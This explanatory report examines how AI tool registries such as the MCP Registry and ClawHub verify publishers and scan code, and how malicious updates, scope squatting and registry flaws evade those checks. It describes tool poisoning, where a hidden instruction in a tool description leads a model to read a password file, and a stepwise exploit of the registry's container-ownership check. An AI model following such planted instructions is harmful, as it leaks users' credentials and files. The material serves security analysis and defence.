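# Trust in AI tool registries: publisher checks, unreviewed code and malicious updates

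## How an AI tool gets from a registry to a user's machine

An AI tool registry is a public catalogue of software that AI assistants can run to do things such as send an email, query a database or edit a file. Much of this software follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, and anyone can write one. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in the official MCP Registry in August 2026, eleven months after the registry's earliest record. A user who installs a server relies on its publisher for both the current code and every later change to it.

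Suppose a user wants an assistant to send email. The assistant is an application such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code, known in MCP as the host. For each server the user adds, the host creates a client, a component that handles the connection to that one server. The server provides the email tool.

### The listing and the package

The user finds an entry called "Email Integration" in a marketplace. *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, a page of the Model Context Protocol's documentation, contains a sample record for such a tool. The record has a name (`io.github.username/email-integration-mcp`), a one-line description, a version number (1.0.0), and a pointer to version 1.0.0 of a package on npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. The namespace, `io.github.username`, belongs to a GitHub account, and the registry checks that the publisher controls that account before it accepts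 the listing.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official registry holds descriptions and pointers but no code, which is kept in package registries such as npm and PyPI (for Python). Some records give a web address instead of a package, in which case the code stays on the publisher's own machine. Of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected, 73.1% named a package and 35.9% named a web address, with some naming both.

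Most users never see the official registry. Its maintainers built it for marketplaces and other catalogues, which copy its records at intervals (the documentation suggests once an hour) and can add ratings or choose which entries to list. The email entry has therefore passed through at least two catalogues by the time the user clicks on it, but those catalogues never held the program itself.

### Launch: local and remote servers

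The host now needs a command that starts the server. For an npm package, this is usually `npx` followed by the package's name. `npx` downloads the package into a cache and runs it, and `uvx` does the same for Python packages. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), the client then starts the server as a subprocess on the user's computer and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output. An npm package may also include scripts that run during installation, before the server starts. The npm manual describes a setting that lists the packages allowed to run such scripts.

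This kind of server, called a local server, normally runs with the user's own permissions, so it can open the same files and use the same network as the user. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore requires any client with one-click installation to show the exact command, warn that it will execute code, and wait for approval. It recommends but does not require a sandbox, which limits the files and connections a program can reach. The user in the example approves a line such as `npx -y @username/email-integration-mcp`, which identifies the package but doesn't show what it does.

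A remote server runs on its operator's machine, and the client reaches it over the web. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses the example of a server offered by Sentry, an error-tracking company. A remote server has no direct access to the user's disk, which removes the worst danger of a local server, but the user never sees its code. An expert could open the downloaded files of a local server, although the official registry also accepts closed-source packages, whose files may be hard to read.

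### From the tool list to the call

Once the server is running, the client requests a list of the tools the server offers. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, sets the rules for this exchange.

1. The client sends a request named `tools/list`.
2. The server replies with a tool definition for each tool: a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input format that sets out which values the tool needs. For the email server one definition might have the name `send_email`, the description "Send an email from the user's account", and three inputs for recipient, subject and body.
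3. The host merges these definitions with those from every other connected server and places them in the model's context, the text from which the model works.
4. The user asks the assistant to write to a colleague. The model compares the request with the descriptions and picks `send_email`.
5. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the values that the model has filled in.
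6. The server runs its code and returns a result, and the host adds that result to the model's context.

A tool's description matters more than one in an ordinary program's manual, because the model chooses a tool largely by reading its description. The publisher writes this text, and the server sends it again each time it receives a `tools/list` request.

The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the client display the inputs before sending them. This protects against a model that picks the wrong recipient. It does much less against a dishonest server, because the confirmation shows the tool's inputs, not what the server's code does with them. The server could add a hidden recipient after the user approves a correct message, as an unofficial server for the Postmark email service did.

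### Skills

A skill takes a shorter path to the user's machine. It is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI agent (an assistant that carries out a task in several steps) loads for a particular kind of task. A skill for customer email might explain how to structure a reply and when to copy in a manager. The agent reads the instructions as text, so a skill made only of instructions needs no server or tool list. Registries also list skills, and Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes* describe a search function for them.

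Skills can also direct the agent to material outside the installed folder. If the email skill includes an instruction to read a style guide at some web address before writing, the guide in practice becomes part of the skill's instructions, although the user never installed it.

### Where a change can enter

The working email tool now consists of several pieces that different people control, and each can change after the user has approved the tool.

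| Piece | Who can change it | How the change reaches the user |
|---|---|---|
| Registry record | The publisher, by issuing a new version | Marketplaces copy the new record, which may point to a different package or web address |
| Package | Anyone able to publish under the package's name | The launcher downloads the newer version |
| Dependencies (other software that the package needs) | The publishers of those other packages | The launcher downloads them with the package, sometimes in newer versions while the tool's own version number stays the same |
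| Remote service | The operator of the machine | The next call runs the new code, and the user downloads nothing |
| Tool definitions | Whoever controls the server's code | The client receives the new text at its next `tools/list` request |
| Web page that a skill cites | The owner of the page | The agent reads the new text the next time it follows the skill |

Only a change to the first piece has to leave a trace in the official registry. A publisher cannot edit a published record and, under the Model Context Protocol registry's versioning rules, must issue a new one with a new version string, which the registry marks as "latest" where appropriate. The other five pieces can change without any change to the record. Tool definitions are the most striking omission from the record because they are what the model reads. Kraishan found them in none of the 72,606 records, because the registry's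 format has no field for them.

Christian Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can change tool descriptions at will or on a timer, without any action by the user. A local server needs a package update first, which gives the user or a security program a chance to inspect the new version, though Schneider adds that few do.

### Newer code at start-up

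Users have even less chance to inspect an update when the launcher fetches it automatically. The sample registry record names an exact version of the package, but the command in the user's settings doesn't have to. Mack Chi writes in *Pin your MCP server versions*, a guide from the software vendor Archestra, that most introductory instructions for MCP servers still give an `npx` command with no version. A server started this way can change between sessions without warning, so a user who restarts the assistant may get an email tool that runs different code.

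jeff-an (2024), a user of npm's public issue tracker, reported in *npx does not fetch latest possible semvar match* that `npx`, when given a range of acceptable versions, kept running an old cached copy instead of the newest version in the range. So if a command gives no version, or only a range of versions, users can't be sure which code it will run. Two colleagues with identical settings may have different versions of the same tool, and neither can tell from the settings file.

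A user can remove most of this uncertainty by specifying the version in the command. For `npx`, the user writes the package's name followed by `@` and the version number, as Flavio Copes' *The npx Node Package Runner* explains; for `uvx`, the separator is `==`. The Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* explains that the user instead installs a Rust package once with `cargo install`, and the host then runs the installed program directly. Newer code arrives only when someone installs the package again.

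### How a server announces a changed tool list

An MCP server can also tell a client that its tools have changed, though how it does so depends on the protocol version. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, removed the opening handshake and sessions, so each request now stands alone (Model Context Protocol release announcement, 2026). It also moved change notices to a new channel (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). On the day of the release, support was still rolling out across Anthropic's own products, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

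Under the current rules, a client that wants notices of changes to the tool list must open a stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request and set an option for them. The Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids the server to send any type of notice that the client has not requested. When the list changes, the server should send `notifications/tools/list_changed`, a short message that does not describe the changes. The client then sends `tools/list` again and receives the full current list. The protocol's message sequence has no step between that request and the response for the user to approve the new definitions.

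The notice helps clients keep their tool lists current, but it is not a reliable warning of malicious changes. Sending it is recommended but not required, and a dishonest publisher has good reason not to send it. A client might not subscribe to notices, or might ignore those it receives. In a forum post titled *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user of the coding assistant Cursor reported that its command-line version ignored the notices and picked up new tools only after a restart. New definitions can also arrive without a notice, because each tool list now comes with a suggested lifetime (five minutes in the specification's example), after which a client may fetch the list again. And if the publisher changes the code behind `send_email` but not its definition, the tool list stays the same, so no notice is due.

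A remote server's list of tools must not vary from one connection to another, but it may vary with the client's credentials, so that a server can offer administrators more tools than ordinary staff. A reviewer who logs in with a test account may therefore see a different list from the one a customer's assistant receives.

### Why one bad tool can do much harm

An email server needs a password or access token for the user's account, which the user supplies during set-up. Whoever controls the server's code can then use that credential. A local server can also read any file that the user can read. The Model Context Protocol security guidance gives the example of a start-up command that launches a package and then sends the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers, to an outside address.

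The other route is through the model. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. But the model reads the tool definitions from all servers in one shared context. A publisher can hide an instruction in the description of an email tool, such as to read a password file before sending any message, and the model may carry it out with a file tool from another, legitimate server. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. It requires no malicious code, so a reviewer who examined only what the program does could miss it. Tool results and the text of a skill pose the same danger.

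Errico and colleagues borrow a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison for when an agent can leak private data. The agent needs access to the data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Many tools provide only one of these, but a tool that reads and sends email provides all three, because the inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the tool can send replies.

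## What registries check before listing a tool

To list the email server in the official MCP Registry, a publisher must first prove control of the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name. The registry then checks the package for a marker that repeats the name. Neither step examines what the program does. Some other registries do examine the code, including ClawHub, a registry of skills and plugins for the AI agent OpenClaw, which scans each release before anyone can install it.

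### Proving control of a name

The names a publisher can use depend on how they log in. Under the Model Context Protocol's authentication rules, a publisher who logs in with GitHub can use the namespace `io.github.` followed by their username. A publisher who proves control of a domain can use a namespace made from the domain with its parts in reverse order, so the owner of example.com publishes under `com.example`.

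Publishers can log in with any free GitHub account. They run `mcp-publisher`, a command-line program that prints a web link and a short code. They open the link, sign in to GitHub and enter the code. The registry then issues a digital pass that lasts five minutes and works only for that account's namespace, according to GCVE's *GHSA-2V5F-5R6W-P67R* (2026), a security advisory about the registry.

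A publisher can also automate releases with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running jobs such as tests and builds. GitHub issues the job a signed identity token, which the registry accepts in place of a personal login. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry* (2025) requires the job to run in one of the account's own repositories.

GitHub organisations have namespaces too, and only an Owner of the organisation may publish there. The interactive login can't currently confirm that role, because GitHub sends it an empty list of memberships. An Owner has to use GitHub Actions instead, or create a personal access token that can read the organisation's membership. The token needs no access to repositories, because the registry "never reads or writes your code", according to the Model Context Protocol's guide.

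Domain owners prove control with a pair of cryptographic keys:

1. The publisher generates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key.
2. The publisher posts the public key in a place that only someone in control of the domain can edit. One option is a text record in the domain's DNS settings (DNS is the internet's directory of domain names). The other is a file on the domain's website, at the fixed path `/.well-known/mcp-registry-auth`.
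3. At login, `mcp-publisher` signs a timestamp with the private key.
4. The registry fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. If the check succeeds, the publisher may use the domain's namespace.

A DNS record covers the domain and its subdomains, whereas the website file covers only the domain. The registry does not follow redirects when it requests the file. Because the request comes from the registry's own servers, a login can fail when a website's firewall blocks automated visitors.

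The registry tries every valid key it finds in the domain's DNS records, and the guide advises owners to delete keys they have retired. Until they do, a former employee who kept a copy of an old private key could still publish under the company's name.

### Matching the listing to the package

Without a second check, the owner of any namespace could list someone else's package as their own. The registry therefore requires most packages to contain the server's registered name, a rule that Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the official reference, describes as a protection against impersonation. Only someone who can publish a package can put the name into it. The Model Context Protocol's rules put the marker in a different place for each type of package:

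- **npm:** a field called `mcpName` in the package's description file, `package.json`.
- **PyPI and NuGet** (the package registry for Microsoft's .NET): the text `mcp-name:` followed by the server's name, anywhere in the readme. A publisher may hide it in a comment.
- **Containers** (packages that bundle a program with the system files it needs): a label called `io.modelcontextprotocol.server.name`.
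- **MCPB files** (single-file bundles of an MCP server): no name marker. The file must come from a release page on GitHub or GitLab, its web address must contain the letters "mcp", and the registry record must include the file's hash.

In the email example, a stranger could not list `@username/email-integration-mcp` under another namespace, because the package's `mcpName` field contains the original publisher's name. The stranger could still copy the code into a new package, give it a new `mcpName` and list that.

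The MCPB rules establish much less about ownership, since any publisher can compute the hash of a public file. They do offer some protection against later changes. The registry does not validate the hash, but MCP clients do before installation. Published records are permanent, so if someone swaps the file after listing, it no longer matches the recorded hash and the client can detect the change.

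Containers are more exposed to a swap after listing. A record can identify a container by a tag, such as `1.0.0`, or by a digest, which is a hash of its contents. The container's owner can usually move a tag to different contents later, and the registry's label check covers only the contents at the time of listing. A digest prevents such a swap, but the registry does not require one.

Records that give only a web address have no package to inspect, so none of these markers applies. The operator of a remote email server can prove control of example.com and list the server without showing anyone its code.

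### Who checks the code

According to the Model Context Protocol's overview of the official registry, the registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and PyPI, and to marketplaces. The registry's own automatic checks on a record's content only limit the length and format of its text fields, mainly to prevent spam.

The Model Context Protocol registry's maintainers tell users in their moderation policy to "assume minimal-to-no moderation" and warn that the registry may still contain content that breaks its rules. They run it as a community project and have little capacity to look for bad entries themselves.

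Registries remove malware, illegal content, spam and servers that do not work. They leave in place buggy servers, servers with security vulnerabilities and servers that duplicate one another. A non-malicious server would therefore not be removed for a known weakness that would let an attacker read a user's email.

The rules on impersonation are less clear. The September 2025 launch announcement for the Model Context Protocol's registry listed impersonation of legitimate services as a reason to block an entry. The moderation policy doesn't list impersonation separately as removable content, although some cases might count as spam, malware or copyright violation.

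A shortage of staff is only one of the maintainers' reasons for this permissive approach. Companies and volunteers had already built their own catalogues when the registry launched, and the maintainers did not want to displace them. They also expected users to want different rules. For example, a bank might accept only a handful of servers, while a hobbyist might want all of them. A shared list with few restrictions can supply both, with each marketplace applying its own standards.

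This division of work depends on someone downstream doing the checks. The moderation policy names GitHub's own catalogue, the GitHub MCP Registry, as an example of a place for closer moderation. But GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells publishers that downstream registries, including GitHub's, pick up new versions automatically, so a publisher who releases version 1.0.1 of the email server does not have to submit it to GitHub for separate approval. GitHub could still scan the new version after copying its record.

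Remote servers are harder to check than npm packages, which npm can at least scan. No package registry holds a remote server's code, and a marketplace can only test how the server behaves from outside.

The registry is still in preview, as it was at launch. According to its Model Context Protocol documentation, breaking changes or data loss may occur before general availability, so marketplaces that depend on the registry have no guarantee that its current records or rules will last.

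### What happens when a registry removes a tool

According to the Model Context Protocol's FAQ, a user who discovers a malicious server has to report it first to the package registry that holds the code, such as npm, and then on the MCP Registry's public GitHub issue tracker. Both reports are needed because npm can take down only the package, and the MCP Registry can change only the listing.

When the MCP Registry's maintainers remove a server, they set its status to "deleted". Under the Model Context Protocol's policy, programs that read the registry can normally still access the record, and marketplaces "may" then drop the server from their own lists. In extreme cases, such as when the record's text is itself unlawful, the maintainers may overwrite or erase the record.

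The email server's entry stays visible in a marketplace until the marketplace fetches the new status and acts on it. The delay may be short with hourly copying, but a marketplace that ignores the status will keep offering the tool. The npm package also stays available until npm acts, and the start-up command in a user's settings will continue to fetch and run it.

The change in status does not delete the tool from a user's computer, stop it from running or shut down a remote server. The user might learn of the problem from a marketplace or a security company.

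According to the Model Context Protocol's FAQ, publishers cannot delete or unpublish their own servers. They can issue a new version to correct a serious mistake, but the earlier record stays. Publishers who think the maintainers wrongly removed a server can appeal through the same public issue tracker.

### Faults in the official registry's checks

The Owner-only rule for organisations replaced one that let any member of a GitHub organisation publish under its name. The Model Context Protocol's guide says the change stops ordinary members from publishing or overwriting the organisation's servers. Under the old rule, if a company had 500 members on GitHub, an attacker could publish an official-looking server by taking over any one of their accounts.

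The container check had a different fault, which the maintainers fixed in version 1.7.9 of the registry's software. To read a container's label, the registry has to contact the store that holds the container, such as Docker Hub. Docker Hub limits how often an anonymous visitor may do this. When the registry exceeded the limit, its software skipped the ownership check and accepted the listing. This flaw has the identifier CVE-2026-45781, and GCVE's copy of the advisory describes how an attacker could have triggered it:

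1. The attacker logs in to the registry with a free GitHub account.
2. The attacker submits about 100 listings that name real Docker Hub containers without the required label. The registry rejects them all, but each attempt uses up one of the 100 lookups that Docker Hub allows every six hours. At the registry's own limit of three requests a second, this takes about 33 seconds.
3. Docker Hub begins to answer "too many requests".
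4. The attacker submits one more listing, which pairs a server name in the attacker's namespace with a well-known company's container. The registry can't read the label and accepts the listing anyway.

According to a comment in the code, the programmers chose this behaviour to put convenience for publishers ahead of strict validation during heavy traffic. For every other package type, the registry rejected the listing if the lookup failed. The container check could also lapse without an attack, whenever ordinary traffic exhausted the limit.

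Ryan Vonbrubeck, who reported the flaw, tested it on a local copy of the registry's publishing code with a simulated container store. The code rejected a listing when the store reported that the container did not exist, but accepted it when the store returned "too many requests". Vonbrubeck did not try the attack on the live registry, so the test shows the fault in the code but not that anyone exploited it.

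Vonbrubeck rated the severity as medium, but the maintainers lowered it to 3.5 out of 10, reasoning that the attacker could publish only within the attacker's own namespace and that users would still download the company's genuine container. That is a fair assessment of the immediate harm, but updates appear to increase the risk. An attacker could attract users with a respected company's container and later issue a version that points to a malicious one. The malicious container would pass the normal ownership check because the attacker could add the correct label to it.

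A third flaw, in the GitHub Actions login, could have let an attacker publish under somebody else's name. A GitHub identity token includes an "audience", a value that indicates which service should accept it, but different installations of the registry software used the same audience. If a publisher logged in to a registry that an attacker controlled, the attacker could present the publisher's token to another registry. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) describes the result as unauthorised publication or updates under the victim's GitHub name. This flaw is more serious than the container flaw for anyone who trusts a familiar namespace, although the attacker first needs a publisher to use a malicious or compromised registry.

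GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* lists two further flaws from 2026 that threatened the registry and its visitors more than name ownership. Certain unusual internet addresses could get past a filter in the website-file check and make the registry connect to private machines. A publisher could also put a script in the field for a server's website address, and a visitor's browser might then run it on the registry's public catalogue page.

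### ClawHub's scans

ClawHub checks ownership and examines the files. According to its May 2026 documentation, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish, a delay that slows down people who create accounts in bulk for abuse. Publishers upload their skills and plugins to ClawHub itself, so it has the files to scan.

OpenClaw's *Publishing* describes how ClawHub checks a release before listing it. ClawHub first checks that the publisher may act for the chosen owner, either a person or an organisation. It then validates the name, version, files and source information, stores the release as pending and scans it. The release does not appear in search and nobody can install it until the scans succeed. ClawHub does not publish the release if the scans find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out.

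ClawHub holds and scans updates in the same way, so a publisher who has offered a harmless email skill for months can't send version 2.0 straight to users.

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the main test as coherence, or whether a tool's name, description and requested powers match its content. An email skill may reasonably ask for an email password, but a calculator that asked for one would look suspicious. The audit uses several programs, including A.I.G from the Chinese company Tencent, which checks a skill's instructions for known vulnerability patterns. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, then evaluates these findings together with the skill's files and permissions.

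Users see two ratings. The risk level (low, medium or high) describes how much power the tool has, and the audit status tells the user how to respond:

- **Pass:** the audit found no visible issue above low risk.
- **Review:** the user should read the findings before installing.
- **Warn:** the audit found a high-impact concern.
- **Malicious:** the user should not install the release.

Two other labels mark audits that are unfinished or have failed. A legitimate tool that publishes posts to a user's account might receive "Review" with medium risk, because it can do damage even when it works as intended. OpenClaw warns that a pass does not guarantee safety, and it hides low-confidence findings from the public summary.

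The scanners can't check everything. The current version of A.I.G can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent supplies a fix. The audit covers the files that the publisher submits, so if a web page that a skill cites changes later, ClawHub has no new release to scan.

Unlike the MCP Registry's old container check, ClawHub keeps a release unpublished when a scan times out. This protects users but sometimes delays honest publishers. OpenClaw's documentation records a production timeout on a skill made up of a single 7,877-byte file, about a few pages of text.

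A separate program, Plugin Inspector, checks plugins for technical faults after ClawHub accepts them and again each night. It never blocks a release, and its findings appear on a tab of the plugin's page. The nightly checks can reveal a problem that the first check missed, but a user who had already installed the plugin would have to return to the page to see it.

Much of this screening came after attackers had published malicious skills. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that findings from early campaigns led ClawHub to work with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main defences from February to May 2026. On 1 June ClawHub announced that the chip company NVIDIA would also help with screening.

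### Scope squatting on ClawHub

ClawHub scanned code, but for a time it did not stop accounts from publishing plugins under other publishers' scopes. A scope is a prefix in a plugin's name, such as `@openclaw/`, that appears to identify its publisher. In June 2026 the security company Manifold Security found 23 plugins under `@openclaw` and `@clawhub` that belonged to unrelated accounts, including one called `@openclaw/security-gate`. Researchers call this practice scope squatting.

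Underhill (2026) reports in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* that 557 of the catalogue's 1,508 plugins had a scope, so the 23 plugins squatting official scopes made up about 4% of the scoped plugins. ClawHub's documentation already required a scope to match the publisher, but the platform did not enforce this consistently. According to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, ClawHub had not restricted official scopes to their owners for every package already published. A rule for new uploads does little about misleading names already in the catalogue.

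Manifold reviewed all 23 plugins by hand and found no malicious code. But HEAL Security reports that some could make payments without human involvement, run commands on the user's machine or export an agent's settings. A user who believed OpenClaw had written the plugins might grant this access more readily.

Manifold reported the problem on 17 June. Within two days, ClawHub had removed all 23 from its listings and added a formal process for name disputes. ClawHub now rejects a plugin if its scope doesn't match its owner. OpenClaw's publishing rules also forbid publishers from labelling skills with topics such as "official", "verified" or "trusted", which could create the same false impression.

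To claim a disputed name, an organisation opens a public request with evidence such as its GitHub account history, proof that it controls a domain, or ownership of the same name on npm. According to OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, staff may transfer the name, hide the existing listing, ask for more proof or decline the request. They also consider how people already use the name, so a matching trademark does not automatically decide the claim.

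Under OpenClaw's disclosure policy, ClawHub's staff do not normally announce flaws in the service itself unless a flaw has affected users or users need to act. The MCP Registry has a longer public record of faults in its checks, but that may be due more to its open code and published advisories than to weaker security.

### How the registries compare

The table below includes Open VSX, a marketplace for extensions to code editors such as Cursor. Attackers published malware there under names that imitated legitimate publishers. Gooding (2026), in *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign*, reports that Open VSX later removed three of these names from its list of malicious extensions so the impersonated publishers could claim them. A dash means that the table does not cover a rule; the registry may still have one.

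| Registry | Proof of identity | Code checked before listing | Updates rechecked | Removal reaches installed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | GitHub account or domain key, plus a name marker in most packages | No; package registries and marketplaces have this task | Ownership only, when the publisher lists a new version | No; removal changes the listing's status |
| GitHub MCP Registry | Copies listings from the official registry; a public GitHub repository shows "verified ownership" | – | New versions arrive automatically; any further check – | – |
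| ClawHub | Permission to publish for the named owner; a plugin's scope must match | Yes, by automated scans | Yes, each release before publication | Undocumented in its moderation rules |
| Open VSX | – | – | – | Keeps a list of malicious extensions; effect on installed copies – |
| Docker's MCP catalogue, skills.sh, Anthropic's directory, OpenAI's directory | – | – | – | – |

The official registry and ClawHub differ most in how they treat updates. When the publisher of the email server lists a new version, the official registry repeats its ownership check. If the publisher releases a new version on npm without listing it, the registry checks nothing, but users whose start-up command doesn't specify a version may still receive the new code. ClawHub scans every release it distributes, so a publisher can't bypass the scan by leaving the listing unchanged.

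ClawHub also offers a stricter form of automated publishing. After a first manual release, a plugin's managers can name one GitHub repository and one workflow (the file that defines an automated job). Under OpenClaw's rules, the job can then publish without a stored password only if both match the identity token that GitHub issues. Even with this setting, some releases use an ordinary ClawHub token, which an attacker could steal.

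Neither registry documents a way to remove a tool from machines that already run it. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that staff can hide or revoke a listing, ban its publisher and cancel the publisher's access tokens. These measures prevent new installations and further releases, but the page describes no way to disable installed copies. If a malicious version of the email skill passed the scans and ClawHub removed it a day later, people who had already installed it would have to find out and delete it themselves.

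## What proof of ownership establishes and what it leaves open

An ownership check proves only that a publisher controlled a particular account, domain or package when they listed a tool. Someone who installs the tool also assumes that the publisher is the company they have in mind, that it is honest, and that the code is safe and will stay safe. If the tool runs on a remote server, they also assume that the operator runs the same code it has made public.

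### What a user has to believe

| Claim | What an ownership check contributes | What else could support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| This party controls the name | Direct proof, as of the last login | – |
| It is the organisation users think it is | Some help, mainly when users already know the domain | A link to the listing from the organisation's own website |
| It means no harm | Nothing | A long public record, or a contract |
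| This version is safe | Nothing | Code review of this exact version |
| The next version will be safe | Nothing | Code review, but only once the version exists |
| The remote service behaves as its public code does | Nothing | Proof from the operator's machine of which program it runs |

A domain is better evidence of identity than a GitHub username. The namespace `com.slack` is useful to a user who knows that the messaging company Slack owns slack.com. But the check covers only the namespace, and the publisher chooses the rest of the name, so any GitHub user could list a server called `slack-mcp-server` under their own account. Errico and colleagues found two unofficial packages on PyPI, `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`, when Slack had no official MCP server. Nothing in the install command indicates that Slack did not write them.

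The Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) forbid publishers from posting servers that falsely imply affiliation with someone else. The maintainers can cite this rule to remove a misleading entry, but only after someone notices it.

Proof of identity is also weak evidence of good intentions. Microsoft's marketplace for Visual Studio Code extensions gives a badge to publishers who prove control of a domain. *Developers Are Victims Too*, a 2024 study of that marketplace, found the badge on 7% of the extensions it had tagged for harmful content, though it relied partly on antivirus engines, which can raise false alarms. Verified publishers can therefore still come under suspicion, but judging whether they are safer than others would require knowing the share of all extensions that have the badge.

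Even a stronger identity check would not establish that a version is safe. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) explains that a publisher's cryptographic signature lets users confirm that a package came from the claimed publisher and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. Malware signed by its own author also passes this check.

Users can't be sure that a remote server runs the code in its public repository. The security company OX Security points out in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) that it may run something entirely different. Add-ons for Amazon's Alexa assistant, also called skills, had a similar problem. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), an earlier study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills found weaknesses that included changes to back-end code after approval.

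### An invented example

Suppose a company called Larkfield owns the domain larkfield.example and publishes an email server as `example.larkfield/email`. Larkfield posts its public key, puts the correct `mcpName` in its npm package and lists version 1.0.0. An independent reviewer reads all the code and correctly finds nothing wrong. Larkfield answers bug reports promptly and gains 2,000 users. Eight months later it releases version 1.1.0, which sends a hidden copy of every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address.

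The ownership checks still pass because Larkfield still controls its domain and the package still contains the right marker. Larkfield doesn't have to list version 1.1.0 in the registry, since npm can deliver it directly. A reviewer could catch the change by examining the new version, but the clean report on version 1.0.0 doesn't cover it.

Security researchers call this kind of malicious update a rug pull. The change may look less suspicious than a hidden recipient. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes a scenario in which the maintainer of a popular server adds usage tracking that also collects users' API keys.

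**A stolen account.** Suppose that Larkfield stays honest, but a thief takes over its npm account and publishes the harmful version there. The registry would reject an attempt to list version 1.1.0, because the thief doesn't have Larkfield's domain key. But the thief has little need to list it, because npm already delivers the package to users. If Larkfield had used a GitHub namespace and the thief had also taken over its GitHub account, the registry would have accepted the listing.

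An ownership check can't distinguish a thief from the owner if both hold the same credential. *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (2024) proposes DiVerify, a system that combines identity claims from independent providers with evidence about the conditions in which someone signed the software. A thief with only one of the required credentials would fail DiVerify's check.

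If Larkfield's founders sold the domain, the keys and the npm package to a buyer who wanted access to users' mailboxes, every ownership check would correctly pass, because the buyer would control the name. But users would be wrong about who was behind the tool. If the sale covered the npm package but not the domain, the buyer could not list new versions under Larkfield's name but could still send them to existing users through npm.

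If Larkfield closes and stops paying for larkfield.example, a stranger can register the domain, post a new public key and log in to the registry. The stranger passes the domain check and can list a version 1.1.0 that points to a new package of their own. They can also pass the package check by putting the right marker in that package. They can't take over the old npm package unless they can reset the account's password through an email address at the lapsed domain.

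A remote server makes this attack easier. The stranger puts a new server at the old address, and users' assistants keep sending requests there. The stranger doesn't need to list anything in the registry, so no registry check fails. OX examined 5,095 hostnames from public MCP listings and found six on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, according to The Hacker News.

A registry could compare the new key with Larkfield's old one and treat the difference as a warning. But honest owners also replace their keys, so a changed key would justify a closer look but not an automatic rejection.

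### The gap between check and use

In each version of the example, the harmful code arrives after the reviewer has finished. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same fault in agents that validate a file or web page and then act after it has changed. That gap may last only seconds, compared with eight months in Larkfield's case.

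A more careful review of version 1.0.0 would not protect users from malicious updates, because an attacker has good reason to keep the first version clean and add harmful code later. The review would still stop careless attackers and force others to build a working tool and wait. But a good report can also help a patient attacker, because users may still rely on it after the code changes.

A tool can also turn harmful while its version number stays the same. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, note that a registry can evaluate only static information when a publisher submits a tool, but the harm may appear only when the tool runs. For instance, the tool might do nothing harmful until a certain date. A person who reads the code could find such a trigger, but a scanner that runs the tool for a few minutes probably would not.

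Checking that a tool's definition has stayed the same is also not enough. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbeID* that a definition recorded at approval does not reveal a later change in what the tool does.

A user's approval can also go out of date. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a test that OX ran on Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, with an older model, Haiku 3.5. A malicious server requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file and received it without the user being asked again. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour after a user grants that permission.

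To close the gap, someone has to review every version, and the user's machine has to run exactly the version that was reviewed. MCP does not ensure the second condition because, according to Shen and colleagues, it gives clients no way to verify that a tool's definition or code has not changed since the user authorised it.

### How small risks add up

The figures in this calculation are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. A company uses 30 tools, and each has a 0.5% chance of turning malicious through an update in any one year. Each tool therefore has a 99.5% chance of staying harmless. If the tools are independent of one another, the chance that at least one turns malicious is:

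1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.14, or about 14%

A review of first versions alone leaves this figure at 14%, because every first version in the example is clean.

Now suppose that someone reviews every update before it reaches the company and catches 80% of the malicious ones. The yearly risk for each tool falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one malicious tool getting through becomes:

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.03, or about 3%

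Independence here means that one tool becoming malicious does not change the chance that another will. Real tools often share a publisher or dependency, so a single stolen account or bad package can affect several at once. Pinning each tool to one version does not always prevent this. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that pinned MCP servers still downloaded new dependencies in tests by the security company Corelight.

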